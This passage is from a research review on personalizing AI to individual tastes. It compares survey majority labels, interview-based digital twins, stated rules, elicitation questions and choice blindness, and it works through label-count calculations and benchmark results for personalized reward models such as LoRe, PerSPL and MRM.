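The golden label for a country is its majority answer, so these scores leave out people who disagree with it, as the majority votes on Alpaca do. If 60% of a country's people give the majority answer to each question, a method with a perfect score would correctly predict a randomly chosen citizen's answer only 60% of the time.

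A full set of majority answers may not describe anyone. If 70% of people give the majority answer to each of 20 questions, and their answers are independent, only about one person in 1,250 gives all 20 majority answers. Real answers are correlated, so more people would match, but most would still differ from the majority on at least one question. Mahbub and colleagues leave modeling individual users to future work.

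Some researchers have models simulate a sample of people instead of giving one typical answer. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, gave six models demographic descriptions, such as a woman in her thirties, and had them answer 100 questions from each of two US surveys. They measured how far each real respondent's full set of answers was from the nearest simulated set. A score of 1 means the simulated people are as close to the real ones as another sample of real people would be, and higher scores mean they are farther away.

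On one of the surveys, the models scored between 1.20 and 1.28, where a lower score means a closer match to the real respondents. A crude generator that drew each answer separately, based only on how common it was among the real respondents, scored 1.16. It had access to the human answers, so it is more a reference point than a fair competitor. Still, its simulated people resembled the real respondents more than the models' did, even though they had no coherent opinions. Some models produced mostly typical people and left out unusual ones, while others produced combinations of answers unlike those of any real respondent. Larger models and more reasoning helped in some cases, but no setting did as well as a generator that also reproduced how pairs of answers go together.

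If the model is told that the poetry reader belongs to a group, such as retired teachers in Ohio, it can guess what that group likes instead of what readers in general like. This helps if the group shares a taste, but it can't distinguish her taste from that of other members.

### Profiles and interviews

A profile combines many facts about one person. Researchers call a model a "digital twin" when they give it such facts and have it answer as that person would. It is useful to compare a digital twin with a model that has only demographics, or with a method that gives everyone the same answer.

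In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI voice interviewer talk to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views on social issues. A language model then used each transcript to predict that person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey. According to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), the original version of the study found that the interview-based simulations were 85% as accurate as people's own answers two weeks later, compared with about 70% for simulations based on demographics.

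These relative figures make the results look better than they are. Park and colleagues revised the study in November 2026 using Claude Opus 5.5, and the new version gives raw accuracy for 150 questions.

| What the prediction uses | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| A short self-description | 59.7% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
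| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Always giving the most common answer is 75% as accurate as people's own retest, even though it uses no information about any individual. Demographics added only about one point to that, while the interview added ten. The combination closed about two thirds of the gap between demographics and the retest. The retest accuracy of 79.5%, like the earlier retest figures, isn't a strict ceiling.

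The interviews helped partly because they overlapped with the survey. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that closely matched interview questions, but the transcripts still contained the answer to about one in ten scored questions and a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentioned being enrolled in school probably had no workplace supervisor. Accuracy was still 67.1% with a random 80% of the transcript removed, so the full two hours weren't necessary.

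The participants also played economic games for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. The interviews and surveys, in which people had described their lives and values at length, didn't help predict these choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics, 0.29 with the combined self-reports, and 0.28 when everyone was predicted to make the average choice. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their earlier ones by 0.21 on average, so there was room for better predictions.

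Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got more discouraging results with a larger set of new tasks in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built digital twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, economic preferences, thinking skills and background. They then ran 19 new studies with the same people, covering 164 outcomes such as attitudes toward hiring algorithms and willingness to share a news article.

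| What the model has | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale, so even random answers score 0.629. Correlation measures whether the twins of people who gave higher answers than others also gave higher answers. Equally accurate predictions can differ in whether they rank people correctly. If two people rate something 2 and 4, predictions of 3 and 3 have the same average error as predictions of 3 and 5, but only the second pair puts the people in the right order.

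A correlation of 0.197 is weak. As an illustration, if answers follow bell curves, a twin with that correlation would correctly pick which of two people gave the higher answer about 56% of the time, compared with about 55% using demographics alone. Peng and colleagues found that the full twins' answers were closer to the answers the model gave with no information about the person than to the person's own.

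### Why a long profile can miss a particular taste

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, reanalyzed these twins and three other sets of simulated people, comparing each with a baseline that predicts the average answer of the other participants. The baseline was more accurate in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. The models had done well mostly by predicting what people in general would say. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly concluded that when models predicted personality from people's writing, a low average error didn't show that a model had captured the individual, with GPT-4 the most convincing exception.

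To see what the models missed, Ahn and colleagues split the variation in people's answers much as the studies of taste split ratings. In one dataset, where people answered the same questions about four weeks apart, 61% of the variance in their departures from the average answer was stable. Of that 61%, 6 percentage points came from a general tendency to give higher or lower answers than other people, and 55 were specific to particular questions. They give the example of a person who likes jazz more than most people do but likes cilantro less.

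The sun rule is a taste of this kind. A reader's age, income and extraversion score might help predict whether she gives generous ratings, but probably not what she thinks of the sun. The model recovered about a third of people's general tendency but only a tenth of the variance specific to particular questions. People's own earlier answers to the same questions, which are in effect labels, recovered 58% of that question-specific variance.

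Changing the model or the prompt helped only a little, leaving most of the question-specific variance unexplained, and fine-tuning on human answers made the results worse. But the profiles held more information than the language models used. The language model explained 5% of the variance in people's departures from the average, while a simple statistical model explained 15% using the same records. So the language models are partly responsible for the failure, though the statistical model had also seen other people's answers to the same questions.

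Relevance probably explains much of the gap between these results and those of Park and colleagues. A two-hour interview about politics, religion and family is useful for predicting answers to a survey on the same topics. Ahn and colleagues found a similar pattern within one dataset. The model's predictions captured 13.4 percentage points of the variance on questions about which policies people supported, but only 0.4 points on the other questions, even though people's answers were about equally stable on both.

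The model may matter too, since Park and colleagues used a newer one. But Peng and colleagues got no better results from GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro than from the older GPT-4.1, and Claude Opus 5.5 still failed on the economic games. A strong model with a long profile of the poetry reader could predict her votes fairly well but perform at chance level on the sun, unless the profile included something relevant, perhaps a mention of the summer she spent painting sunrises.

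### Stated rules

The reader's statement "I like poems about the sun" can replace the entire profile. Under the toy prior used earlier, identifying her criterion takes 10 bits. Her statement provides all 10, while her choice between two poems provides at most one.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much stated criteria help. The benchmark contains 2,830 pairs of answers to questions about the arts, lifestyle and society. In each pair, one answer meets a particular user's criteria and the other is designed to avoid them. Without any information about the user, the best model chose the right answer 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject. When given the criteria, the same model was right 98% to 99% of the time.

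The score without criteria is above chance because personal criteria overlap with general ones. In one example, the user wanted advice on communicating with a supervisor, which most people would consider part of a good answer anyway. Human raters also found the answers that failed the criteria slightly less helpful in general, rating them 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5, against 4.9 to 5.0 for the others.

The near-perfect score is also a little inflated. Gemini 3 Flash wrote both answers in every pair, deliberately following or avoiding the criteria, and then judged them given those criteria. Real answers would meet some criteria only partly. Still, the result shows that a model can apply a personal rule much more easily than it can infer one.

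When Ma and colleagues pasted users' past questions into the prompt, the judge models were less accurate than with no information about the user. Accuracy recovered, and often exceeded the no-information score, when they trained a separate model to turn the past questions into a list of likely criteria. The questions contained useful information, but the judges couldn't use it in raw form.

A stated rule can also be ambiguous in ways its author may not have considered. The poetry reader's golden labels favor any poem containing the word "sun". A model that takes "about the sun" literally could reject an elegy that mentions the sun only in its last line, and choose a poem about daybreak that never uses the word. Li and colleagues give the example of a user who enjoys articles about tennis. The user might want to follow professional tournaments or improve their own serve, and a model would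 recommend different articles for each.

### Letting the model ask

One remedy is for the model to ask about edge cases. In generative active task elicitation (GATE), Li and colleagues had GPT-4 question people in three ways. It could invent examples for them to judge, such as an article about yoga and mental health. It could also ask yes-or-no questions, such as whether they enjoy articles about health, or open questions, such as what their hobbies are and why they like them. The model chose each new question after the previous answer. Other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences, and in the article task, some labeled examples instead. Every participant had five minutes.

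Each method was scored by the probability that a model gave to the person's actual answers on new items, averaged over the time spent, which favored faster methods. GATE beat the written paragraphs in seven of ten comparisons, and yes-or-no questions beat them in all three domains. For articles, open questions did significantly better than labeling examples. People generally found answering the questions no more demanding than writing a paragraph.

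For articles, five minutes of answering questions was more useful than five minutes of labeling. One possible reason is that a single answer can cover hundreds of articles. A man who says he tries to avoid politics has told the model about every political article at once, whereas he would need to reject several before a model could draw the same conclusion from labels. But there were only 20 to 30 people per method and domain, many of the differences weren't statistically significant, and the model dates from 2023.

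Park and colleagues' AI interviewer also asks follow-up questions, but it follows a general protocol about people's lives that isn't designed for any particular prediction. For the poetry reader, a five-minute conversation about poems would probably be more useful than two hours on her childhood and career. The longer interview makes more sense when the same transcript will be used for many kinds of prediction. Park and colleagues paid participants $60 for the interview and the accompanying surveys and experiments.

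Even a good interviewer can't elicit a rule that the reader doesn't know she follows. If she has never noticed that the sun matters to her, she may say that she likes warmth and optimism. A model using that answer would do well on cheerful poems about the sun and badly on bleak ones.

### When people are wrong about their own reasons

Psychologists have doubted such reports for decades. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. Wu (2026) recounts in *Aligning to Illusions* that people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. They explained their choices by describing differences in the stockings, and nobody mentioned position.

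In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues had people choose the more attractive of two faces, then handed them the photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of 15 trials, the researchers used a card trick to replace the chosen face with the other one. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, people missed 87% of the swaps at the time, and 70% were still undetected after the experiment ended. Some people justified their choice by citing features that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

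The effect also appears when people judge chatbot answers. Wu had 50 people choose between two AI answers and then, in a fifth of the trials, showed them the rejected answer as if they had picked it. They missed 91% of the swaps. One participant chose an answer that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star, but when shown the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, praised it for being specific and accurate. A system that then asked this person for a rule would have learned something false about their preferences.

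*Restoring sight in choice blindness* presents evidence from pupils and behavior that people can notice a swap without mentioning it. In Wu's experiment, 40% of participants showed some form of awareness, though most of them still let most of the swaps pass.

These experiments are weaker evidence against a rule like "I like poems about the sun" than they might seem, because participants had to explain one particular choice, often between options they had no strong feelings about. The stockings were identical, so any reason based on quality had to be wrong. People do better when they care about the subject, but Wu reports that when researchers reversed participants' stated moral and political attitudes, they still noticed only a third to a half of the changes.

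*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. In five studies, people chose between options that differed in several ways, such as homes to rent, and then reported how they had chosen. The researchers inferred from the choices how each person had decided and compared that with the person's report. The reports were often highly accurate, more so than a group of decision scientists had predicted. But accuracy varied a lot between people, so a system can't assume that its user's report is accurate.

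### Checking a rule against choices

A system can test a stated rule by asking the person to make a few choices. Li and colleagues describe a participant who wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" but later accepted one ending in ".edu", which showed that the rule was too narrow.

The examples have to be ones where the stated rule and the real preference predict different reactions. If the poetry reader says she likes poems about the sun but really likes cheerful poems, a gloomy sun poem and a cheerful harbor poem would reveal the mistake. Both rules predict that she'll prefer a cheerful sun poem to a gloomy harbor poem, so that pair wouldn't help.

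Because the reader's choices are noisy, her stated rule shouldn't have to predict all of them. Suppose she makes ten choices and the system keeps her rule if it predicts at least eight. A useless rule, which is right half the time, would pass about 5% of the time. A rule that correctly predicts 80% of her choices would pass about 68% of the time. Requiring ten correct predictions would almost always reject the useless rule, but it would also reject the good one about 90% of the time.

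Checking a rule still takes some labels, but fewer than discovering it, because the reader has already narrowed thousands of possibilities down to one. Explaining her preferences might also change them. In earlier experiments that Wu describes, people who had accepted a swapped face favored it in later choices. Li and colleagues looked for a similar effect and found none. People who had answered the model's questions judged the test items much as others did.

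A failed check can also mean that the reader wants something different from what she picks. Someone who says she likes difficult poems may keep choosing easy ones at the end of a long day. More comparisons would show how often this happens, but she would have to say which preference the model should follow.

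## How many labels are needed in principle?

A reader who can't state her rule for preferring one poem to another can still reveal it by choosing between pairs of poems. Each choice is a label that eliminates the rules that would have picked the other poem. If she prefers a poem with the word "sun" to one with the word "harbor", she can't be following the rule "dislikes 'sun'" or "likes 'harbor'". The number of labels needed depends on how many rules are possible and how many each choice eliminates.

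### Ruling out criteria

The toy prior from earlier has 512 private criteria, each of which involves liking or disliking one of 256 words. Suppose the model already has the information that the reader follows one of these criteria. All label counts for this prior are illustrative calculations, not published results.

A yes-or-no answer is guaranteed to rule out at most half of the list, so finding the right one of N criteria can take at least log₂ N questions, which is nine for 512 criteria. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) studies a method that aims for this minimum. At each step, the method asks the question that splits the remaining hypotheses (here, criteria) most evenly, then discards those that the answer contradicts. Nowak proves that it needs at most a constant multiple of log₂ N questions if the questions meet certain conditions. One condition is that a chain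 of questions links any two questions, and only a few hypotheses imply different answers from one question in the chain to the next.

Asking only nine questions would require unusual pairs of poems. Each of the 256 words would have to appear in exactly one of the two poems for all 512 criteria to produce a winner, so each poem would contain 128 of the words on average. Nowak points out that a question that splits the hypotheses in half may not exist.

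Random pairs are only slightly less efficient. If each wrong criterion has an even chance of agreeing with the reader's choice on any pair, about 511 / 2ⁿ wrong criteria remain on average after n labels.

| Labels | Wrong criteria left, on average |
|---|---|
| 0 | 511 |
| 5 | 16 |
| 9 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 0.12 |
| 16 | 0.008 |

After 16 labels, the chance that any wrong criterion still fits all of them is below 1%. With a list of 20,000 words instead of 256, the reader would need to label only 22 random pairs to get the chance below 1%.

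These counts assume that the reader's criterion is on the list and she never makes a mistake. *Generalized Binary Search For Split-Neighborly Problems* (2018) makes the same two assumptions and cites ways to relax each. The counts for poems also assume that every criterion picks a winner in every pair and that wrong criteria agree with the right one only half the time.

That last assumption is optimistic, since "likes 'sky'" would often pick the same poems as "likes 'sun'". If two rules agreed on 95% of pairs, it would take 90 labels to have a 99% chance of telling them apart. But confusing them would do little harm, because a model that followed the wrong rule would still be right on 95% of pairs.

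### Mistaken choices

If the reader sometimes picks the poem she likes less, a single contradiction no longer proves that a criterion is wrong. With an error rate of e, a label carries at most

1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

bits of information. At an error rate of 10% this is 0.53 bits, so it takes at least 17 labels to supply nine bits.

| Error rate | Most bits per label | Fewest labels for nine bits | Random pairs needed |
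|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 9 | 16 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 17 | about 41 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 33 | about 84 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 76 | about 200 |

The right-hand column shows the number of labels at which, on average, fewer than 0.01 wrong criteria match the reader's choices at least as well as the right one. The 20% row corresponds to the optimistic reading of the retest data on chatbot answers, in which people repeated 68% of their choices.

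Nowak compares two ways of coping with mistakes. One is to ask each question several times and take the majority answer. With a 10% error rate, the model would have to ask each of the nine questions nine times, or 81 times in total, to have a 99% chance of getting all nine majorities right. The other is to give every criterion a weight and adjust the weights after each answer. For example, the model could multiply the weights of the criteria that agree with the answer by 0.8 and the other weights by 0.2. The right criterion can then regain the weight it loses to a few mistaken answers.

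Nowak shows that a version of the weighting method needs a number of questions proportional to log N, as it would if the answers contained no mistakes. The bound for repeating questions is larger by a slowly growing factor. Repetition also works only if the mistakes are independent, which they won't be if the reader remembers her earlier answers.

### Rare features

Real criteria often don't distinguish between the two items in a pair. If about one poem in 39 contains "sun", only one random pair in twenty has the word in exactly one of its poems. In the other nineteen, the reader has to choose on other grounds, so those labels carry no information about her preference for the word. After 20 labels, there is a 36% chance that she hasn't judged any informative pairs.

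Suppose all 256 words are this rare, and the reader tosses a coin whenever her own word doesn't separate the poems. A label on a random pair then carries at most 0.05 bits on average, so getting nine bits takes at least 180 labels. Eliminating wrong criteria takes even more labels, because a label contradicts a given wrong criterion only if the poems differ on its word and the reader's choice goes against it, which happens 2.5% of the time. Bringing the average number of surviving wrong criteria below 0.01 takes 429 labels instead of 16.

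Letting the reader answer "no preference" reduces this to about 110, because that answer rules out every word that appears in only one of the two poems.

Choosing the pairs helps more. Once the model has found that her choices depend on the word "sun", it can show her a pair in which only one poem contains it. If she makes no mistakes, one label shows whether she likes or dislikes the word. With a 10% error rate, one label makes the answer 90% certain and a second matching label makes it almost 99% certain. Wen and colleagues built all their pairs this way, so rarity wasn't an obstacle in their experiment.

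### Tastes that weigh several features

Most people care about more than one feature, and they make more mistakes on close calls. The usual model of such choices is named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model gives each text a score r, and the probability that a person prefers text A to text B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. This fits the retest data, in which people repeated strong preferences more often than slight ones.

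The score can be a weighted sum of features. Suppose a reader gives a poem two points for mentioning the sun and one point for rhyming, and subtracts 0.05 points for every line. An unrhymed ten-line poem that mentions the sun scores 1.5, and a rhymed twenty-line poem that doesn't mention it scores 0, so she would choose the first poem 82% of the time. A model given these three features would still have to estimate their weights.

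The number of labels grows in proportion to the number of weights. Suppose each weight can take one of eight values. Twenty weights then allow 8²⁰, or 2⁶⁰, possible tastes, so finding the right one takes at least 60 labels. Doubling the number of weights to forty squares the number of possible tastes, which raises the minimum to 120 labels. In the toy prior, by contrast, doubling the number of words adds only one label, because only one word matters to the reader.

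Hsu and Mazumdar (2023), in *On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression*, derive how many labels are needed when the examples are random. Their results apply to the Bradley–Terry model if the differences between the two texts' features are normally distributed. If d is the number of weights and ε is the distance between the estimated and true weights, with each set scaled to length one, then the number of labels is proportional to d/ε² when choices are noisy and d/ε when they are almost free of mistakes, ignoring slowly growing factors. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many labels in the noisy case and twice as many in the other. With well-chosen questions, Nowak gets a number proportional to d · log(1/ε), so halving the error adds only a fixed number of questions per weight.

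These are growth rates, but Hsu and Mazumdar also prove a minimum number of labels that can be calculated for a particular case. Some reward models represent a text with 4,096 numbers. If each number had its own weight, and a person chose the text she preferred about two thirds of the time, any method would need at least 986 labels to guarantee an average error of 0.3 or less. An error of 0.3 means picking the wrong text in about 10% of random pairs.

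The weights don't have to be exact. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a reward model only needs to rank texts correctly. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) adds that an estimation error changes the ranking of two texts only if it is larger than the gap between their scores, so close pairs need more labels. The number of labels needed also depends on how well the comparisons connect the texts. If a reader compared sun poems only with other sun poems, and harbor poems only with other harbor poems, a model with no other information about her couldn't infer which group she prefers, however many labels she gave.

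### Learning the features from other people

Few readers would label 986 pairs of poems. Low-rank models reduce the work by learning features from many people and fitting only a few weights for each new person. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, use comparisons from existing users to train a model that gives each text B shared scores, R₁ to R_B. A user's own score for a text is then

r = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_B R_B

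For poems, one shared score might reflect vivid imagery and another brevity. When a new user arrives, LoRe keeps the shared scores fixed and uses the person's labels only to find the weights w₁ to w_B. With eight shared scores instead of 4,096 features, the growth rates above imply that each person must provide roughly 500 times fewer labels.

The method needs fewer labels because it assumes that people's tastes overlap. A table of how much 1,000 readers like each of 10,000 poems has ten million entries. If each poem has five scores, and each reader's weights on those scores account for how much they like it, the whole table follows from 50,000 scores and 5,000 weights. This requires the differences between users to lie mostly along a few main directions, as *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) describes. A taste that hardly anyone shares, such as a taste for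 the sun, probably wouldn't be one of those directions.

LoRe's published accuracies are poor evidence that the method works, because a formatting bug inflated them. Eldagla and colleagues found that the released code stored each preferred answer as plain text but each rejected answer as a list, with brackets and quotation marks. A model could therefore identify the rejected answer by its punctuation. When they fixed the bug, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the general reward model that LoRe builds on.

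The low-rank argument doesn't depend on those figures. Eldagla and colleagues tested their low-rank method by adding artificial tastes to real PRISM data, so that two groups of users preferred opposite things. Accuracy rose from 54% to about 83%. So the method can find individual tastes with that amount of data if the tastes are strong and the model's representation of the text captures them. It gained nothing reliable from the real users' differences, however.

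Unlabeled texts can also help once a person has provided some labels. Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PerSPL*, first fit a low-rank model to each user's labeled comparisons. They then use the model to predict which chatbot responses in a shared pool each user would like or dislike, and train it on the high-confidence predictions. This gave higher average accuracy than LoRe in all of their main tests. But the pool contains no information about any user, so the method still requires some labels from everyone, including new users.

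### A guarantee for any prior

Qiu and colleagues prove a more general result that connects the number of labels to coherence. Their method has N correct labels and chooses the labeling that fits them best, after subtracting a penalty for low coherence. With probability at least 1 − δ, its accuracy is then at least

1 − √[(2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N]

where G = −2χ + log₂ e, and χ is the coherence of the correct labeling under the model's prior.

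Under the toy prior, the sun lover's labels have a coherence of −10 bits, so G is 21.4. For a failure probability of 5%, the numerator is 42.9 + 8.6, or about 51.5. An accuracy of 90% requires the square root to be at most 0.1, so N must be at least 51.5 / 0.01, or about 5,150 labels.

Direct elimination needed only 16 labels. With 100 labels, the formula guarantees 28% accuracy, which is worse than guessing. Guaranteeing 50% takes 207 labels.

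Part of the gap comes from the toy assumption that wrong criteria disagree with the reader half the time. A criterion that is wrong on only one pair in ten is harder to rule out, but doing so still wouldn't take thousands of labels. Such a criterion agrees with all n labels with probability 0.9ⁿ, so 88 labels give a 95% chance of eliminating every criterion on the list that is wrong on at least one pair in ten.

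Most of the gap comes from the bound itself, which also covers labelings that don't fit all the labels. Its error term shrinks only as 1/√N, whereas the chance that a wrong criterion fits all N labels shrinks exponentially. Combining the proof's steps more directly would also cut the requirement by a factor of four, to about 1,290 labels.

So 5,150 labels are certain to be enough, but a method may need fewer. Qiu and colleagues give a similar warning about a related theorem, which identifies the best prior for a worst-case guarantee. A method can be best in the worst case and still do worse than others on typical problems.

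The bound shows how a better prior can reduce the number of labels needed. If the model gave the sun rule a probability of 1 in 16 instead of 1 in 1,024, the number required would fall to about 2,750. If it gave the rule a probability of zero, G would be infinite, and the bound would give no guarantee for any number of labels.

### When the right criterion isn't on the list

Suppose the reader likes poems that remind her of one particular summer, but the model's list contains only the 512 rules about words. Nine questions that each halve the list will leave exactly one rule whatever she answers, so the model would end up with a wrong rule and no sign of the error.

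Sixteen random pairs would be safer. If her choices had nothing to do with the words, the chance that any of the 512 rules matched all 16 would be at most 0.8%. In most cases no rule would fit all her choices, which would show that the list was incomplete.

That warning is weaker if the model allows for mistakes. If the best rule on the list matches 75% of the reader's choices, the model may treat the other 25% as mistakes. More labels would only raise the probability it assigns to that explanation. Showing her some of the pairs again could help, because if she repeats nearly all her choices, random mistakes can't explain the mismatch.

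Nowak proposes a safeguard for searches whose list of hypotheses may not include the right one. The method uses a third of its questions for the efficient search, which selects one hypothesis. It asks another third at random and selects the hypothesis that makes the fewest mistakes on them. It uses the remaining third to compare the two selected hypotheses on questions where they disagree. On average, the final choice has an error rate within √(3/n) of the better of these two, where n is the total number of questions. With 300 questions, that is ten percentage points. The method still can't find a hypothesis that isn't on the list.

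The Bradley–Terry model can fail in the same way. A reader might prefer poem A to poem B, B to C, and C to A, perhaps because she notices something different in each pair. No set of scores can reproduce all three preferences. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when preferences don't fit the model, the best-fitting scores depend on which pairs the person compared. If this reader mostly compared A with B and B with C, the scores would put A first and C last. If she mostly compared B with C and C with A, they would put B first and A last.

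LoRe has a more basic limitation because it requires each user's weights to be zero or more and add up to one. With only one shared score, everyone's weight is one, so someone who loves sun and someone who hates it get identical predictions. Eldagla and colleagues tested this with artificial users who had conflicting tastes. With one shared score, LoRe was right 51% of the time, compared with 89% for a method that allowed negative weights. With two shared scores, LoRe also reached 89%, because the second score could be the reverse of the first.

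When every answer is informative, considering many more candidate rules takes only a few more answers. With 20,000 words, identifying a rule about liking or disliking one word takes at least 16 answers, and identifying a rule about liking or disliking each of two words takes at least 30. But a list of every such rule could still omit a preference for poems that remind the reader of a particular summer.

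## How many labels do current systems need, and which ones?

Mahbub and colleagues gave ICM a handful of correct answers for countries in GlobalOpinionQA. ICM first labels a country's survey questions as usual. The method then asks for the correct answers to the questions whose labels are hardest for the model to predict from the other labels. It fixes those answers and runs the search again, which chooses the remaining labels to fit them.

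For each of the three countries where ICM had done worst, they used four answers, one for each quarter of the data. For comparison, they chose questions at random and by standard active learning, which picks the questions where the model is least confident when it predicts answers from examples.

| Way of choosing the four questions | Nigeria | Britain | Indonesia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest to predict from ICM's other labels | 70% | 76% | 61% |
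| Standard active learning | 37% | 72% | 54% |
| Random | 42% | 61% | 54% |

For Nigeria, questions chosen by ICM led to test accuracy 28 points higher than the same number of random questions. Holding the answers fixed also made the labels less coherent, so the most coherent labels had been wrong in a way that measuring coherence couldn't detect.

There are several reasons not to rely on these figures. The other ten countries showed no significant change. Each figure comes from one random seed, and the ones for Nigeria look noisy. With random questions, 79% of ICM's labels for Nigeria were correct, but the model given those labels as examples scored only 42% on new true-or-false claims, worse than guessing. For Indonesia, 81% of the labels were correct with random questions and 75% with the questions ICM chose, even though random questions led to lower test accuracy.

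No Nigerians took part either. The "human" answers were majority answers from existing surveys, so the experiment is about how a few facts can correct a model's picture of a group.

Four labels would help much less with the poetry reader. Under the toy prior, four random comparisons still leave about 32 of the 511 wrong word rules. Choosing questions as ICM does might not help either. If ICM's labels follow imagery, the hardest pairs to predict are those whose poems have similar imagery, and her choices on those pairs would reveal no more about the sun than those on other pairs.

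### New users with 9 to 50 labels

A personalized reward model scores texts by how much one person is likely to prefer them. Researchers usually train the model on comparisons from one set of users, then adapt it to new users with a few labels from each.

Xu and colleagues' method, PerSPL, combines shared scores with personal weights in the same way as LoRe. It learns two to five shared scores from the 4,096 numbers that Skywork, a general reward model, produces for each text.

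Xu and colleagues tested PerSPL on four datasets. PersonalLLM and HelpSteer2 contain chatbot replies judged by simulated users. Chatbot Arena contains real people's choices between chatbot replies, and Reddit TLDR contains real people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. These are the accuracies for new users:

| | PersonalLLM | HelpSteer2 | Chatbot Arena | Reddit TLDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
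| Users | simulated | simulated | real | real |
| Labels from each new user | 9 | 10 | 12 | 50 |
| Skywork, unpersonalized | 82.4% | 67.4% | 76.9% | 64.6% |
| One model for everyone, trained on pooled labels | 89.0% | 63.2% | 78.1% | 64.3% |
| LoRe | 94.0% | 70.1% | 78.4% | 68.4% |
| PerSPL | 95.5% | 71.2% | 81.0% | 70.1% |

PerSPL beats Skywork by 13 points on PersonalLLM and by 4 to 6 points on the real users. But Skywork gets no further training on these datasets, so part of the gain could come from learning what their users have in common. The pooled model helps to estimate that part, because it learns from the labels of existing users but gives everyone the same predictions. On PersonalLLM, it achieves half of PerSPL's gain over Skywork. On Chatbot Arena, PerSPL beats the pooled model by about three points.

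On Reddit TLDR, the pooled model did no better than Skywork, possibly because of how it was trained. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of model on the same dataset with the same number of labels and got 67.8%. If 67.8% is the right baseline, PerSPL's advantage on this dataset shrinks from about six points to about two.

The Chatbot Arena result also comes from only 38 users, those who had given enough comparisons to be included. Their test sets contained 571 comparisons in total, or about 15 each.

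### Why more labels soon stop helping

On a version of HelpSteer2 with more varied users, using 50 labels from each new user instead of 10 raised PerSPL's accuracy on comparisons only from 65.5% to 66.0%.

The errors can't come from inconsistent users. Human annotators rated every HelpSteer2 reply on five qualities, such as correctness and verbosity. Each simulated user has a weight for each quality and prefers the reply with the higher weighted rating, so a user's choices never contradict one another. PerSPL also has only five weights to fit for each new user, so 50 labels should be enough to estimate them fairly well.

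The more likely problem is that the shared scores don't predict the annotators' ratings well enough. If a user cares only about correctness, another forty comparisons would confirm this, but they wouldn't help much with judging whether a new reply is correct. Labels from existing users can improve the shared scores, and PerSPL improved when Xu and colleagues increased the number of these labels from 50 to 200 per user.

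On the other three datasets, PerSPL has two shared scores. As in LoRe, a user's weights must add up to one, so a weight of 0.7 on one score means 0.3 on the other, and the model learns only one number about each new person. This helps explain why 9 or 12 labels can be enough. It also means that if neither score depends on the sun, no number of labels from the poetry reader would make PerSPL follow her rule.

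*P-GenRM* (2026) reports an even earlier plateau. P-GenRM is a generative reward model, which writes out its judgments in words. On a personalized version of Chatbot Arena, its accuracy was 59.8% with one comparison per user, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. This model may be unable to use more than three labels, even though more labels could contain useful information about a person. The number of comparisons also changed during training, so the increase in accuracy may partly reflect a better-trained model.

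### Learning a better starting point

When a person provides only a few labels, a model's starting weights matter. LoRe learns each new user's weights separately. Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), by Cai and colleagues, instead learns starting weights that are easy to adapt.

MRM trains by treating each existing user as if they were new. It starts from a common set of weights and adjusts them using a tenth of that user's labels. It then tests the adjusted weights on the other nine tenths, and changes both the starting weights and the shared scores so that the same adjustment would work better next time. Users whose labels are still predicted poorly count for more in this step, so that the model doesn't serve only typical users. For a new user, MRM makes one or a few adjustments from the learned starting weights.

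Cai and colleagues tested MRM on real people's choices. Their PRISM data came from 1,287 people with an average of six conversations each, and they kept half of the conversations for testing. For Reddit TLDR, each new user provided 50 labels.

| Accuracy for new users | PRISM | Reddit TLDR |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, unpersonalized | 60.1% | 64.5% |
| One model for everyone, trained on pooled labels | 64.2% | 67.8% |
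| LoRe | 63.1% | 68.6% |
| MRM | 65.2% | 69.6% |

MRM beat the pooled model by one point on PRISM and by just under two on Reddit TLDR. On PRISM, LoRe did worse than the pooled model, and none of the other personalized methods clearly beat it. So most of the improvement over Skywork came from learning what the users had in common. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) describes a conflict in the wider literature, with some studies reporting gains from personalization and others finding that unpersonalized models often do as well or better.

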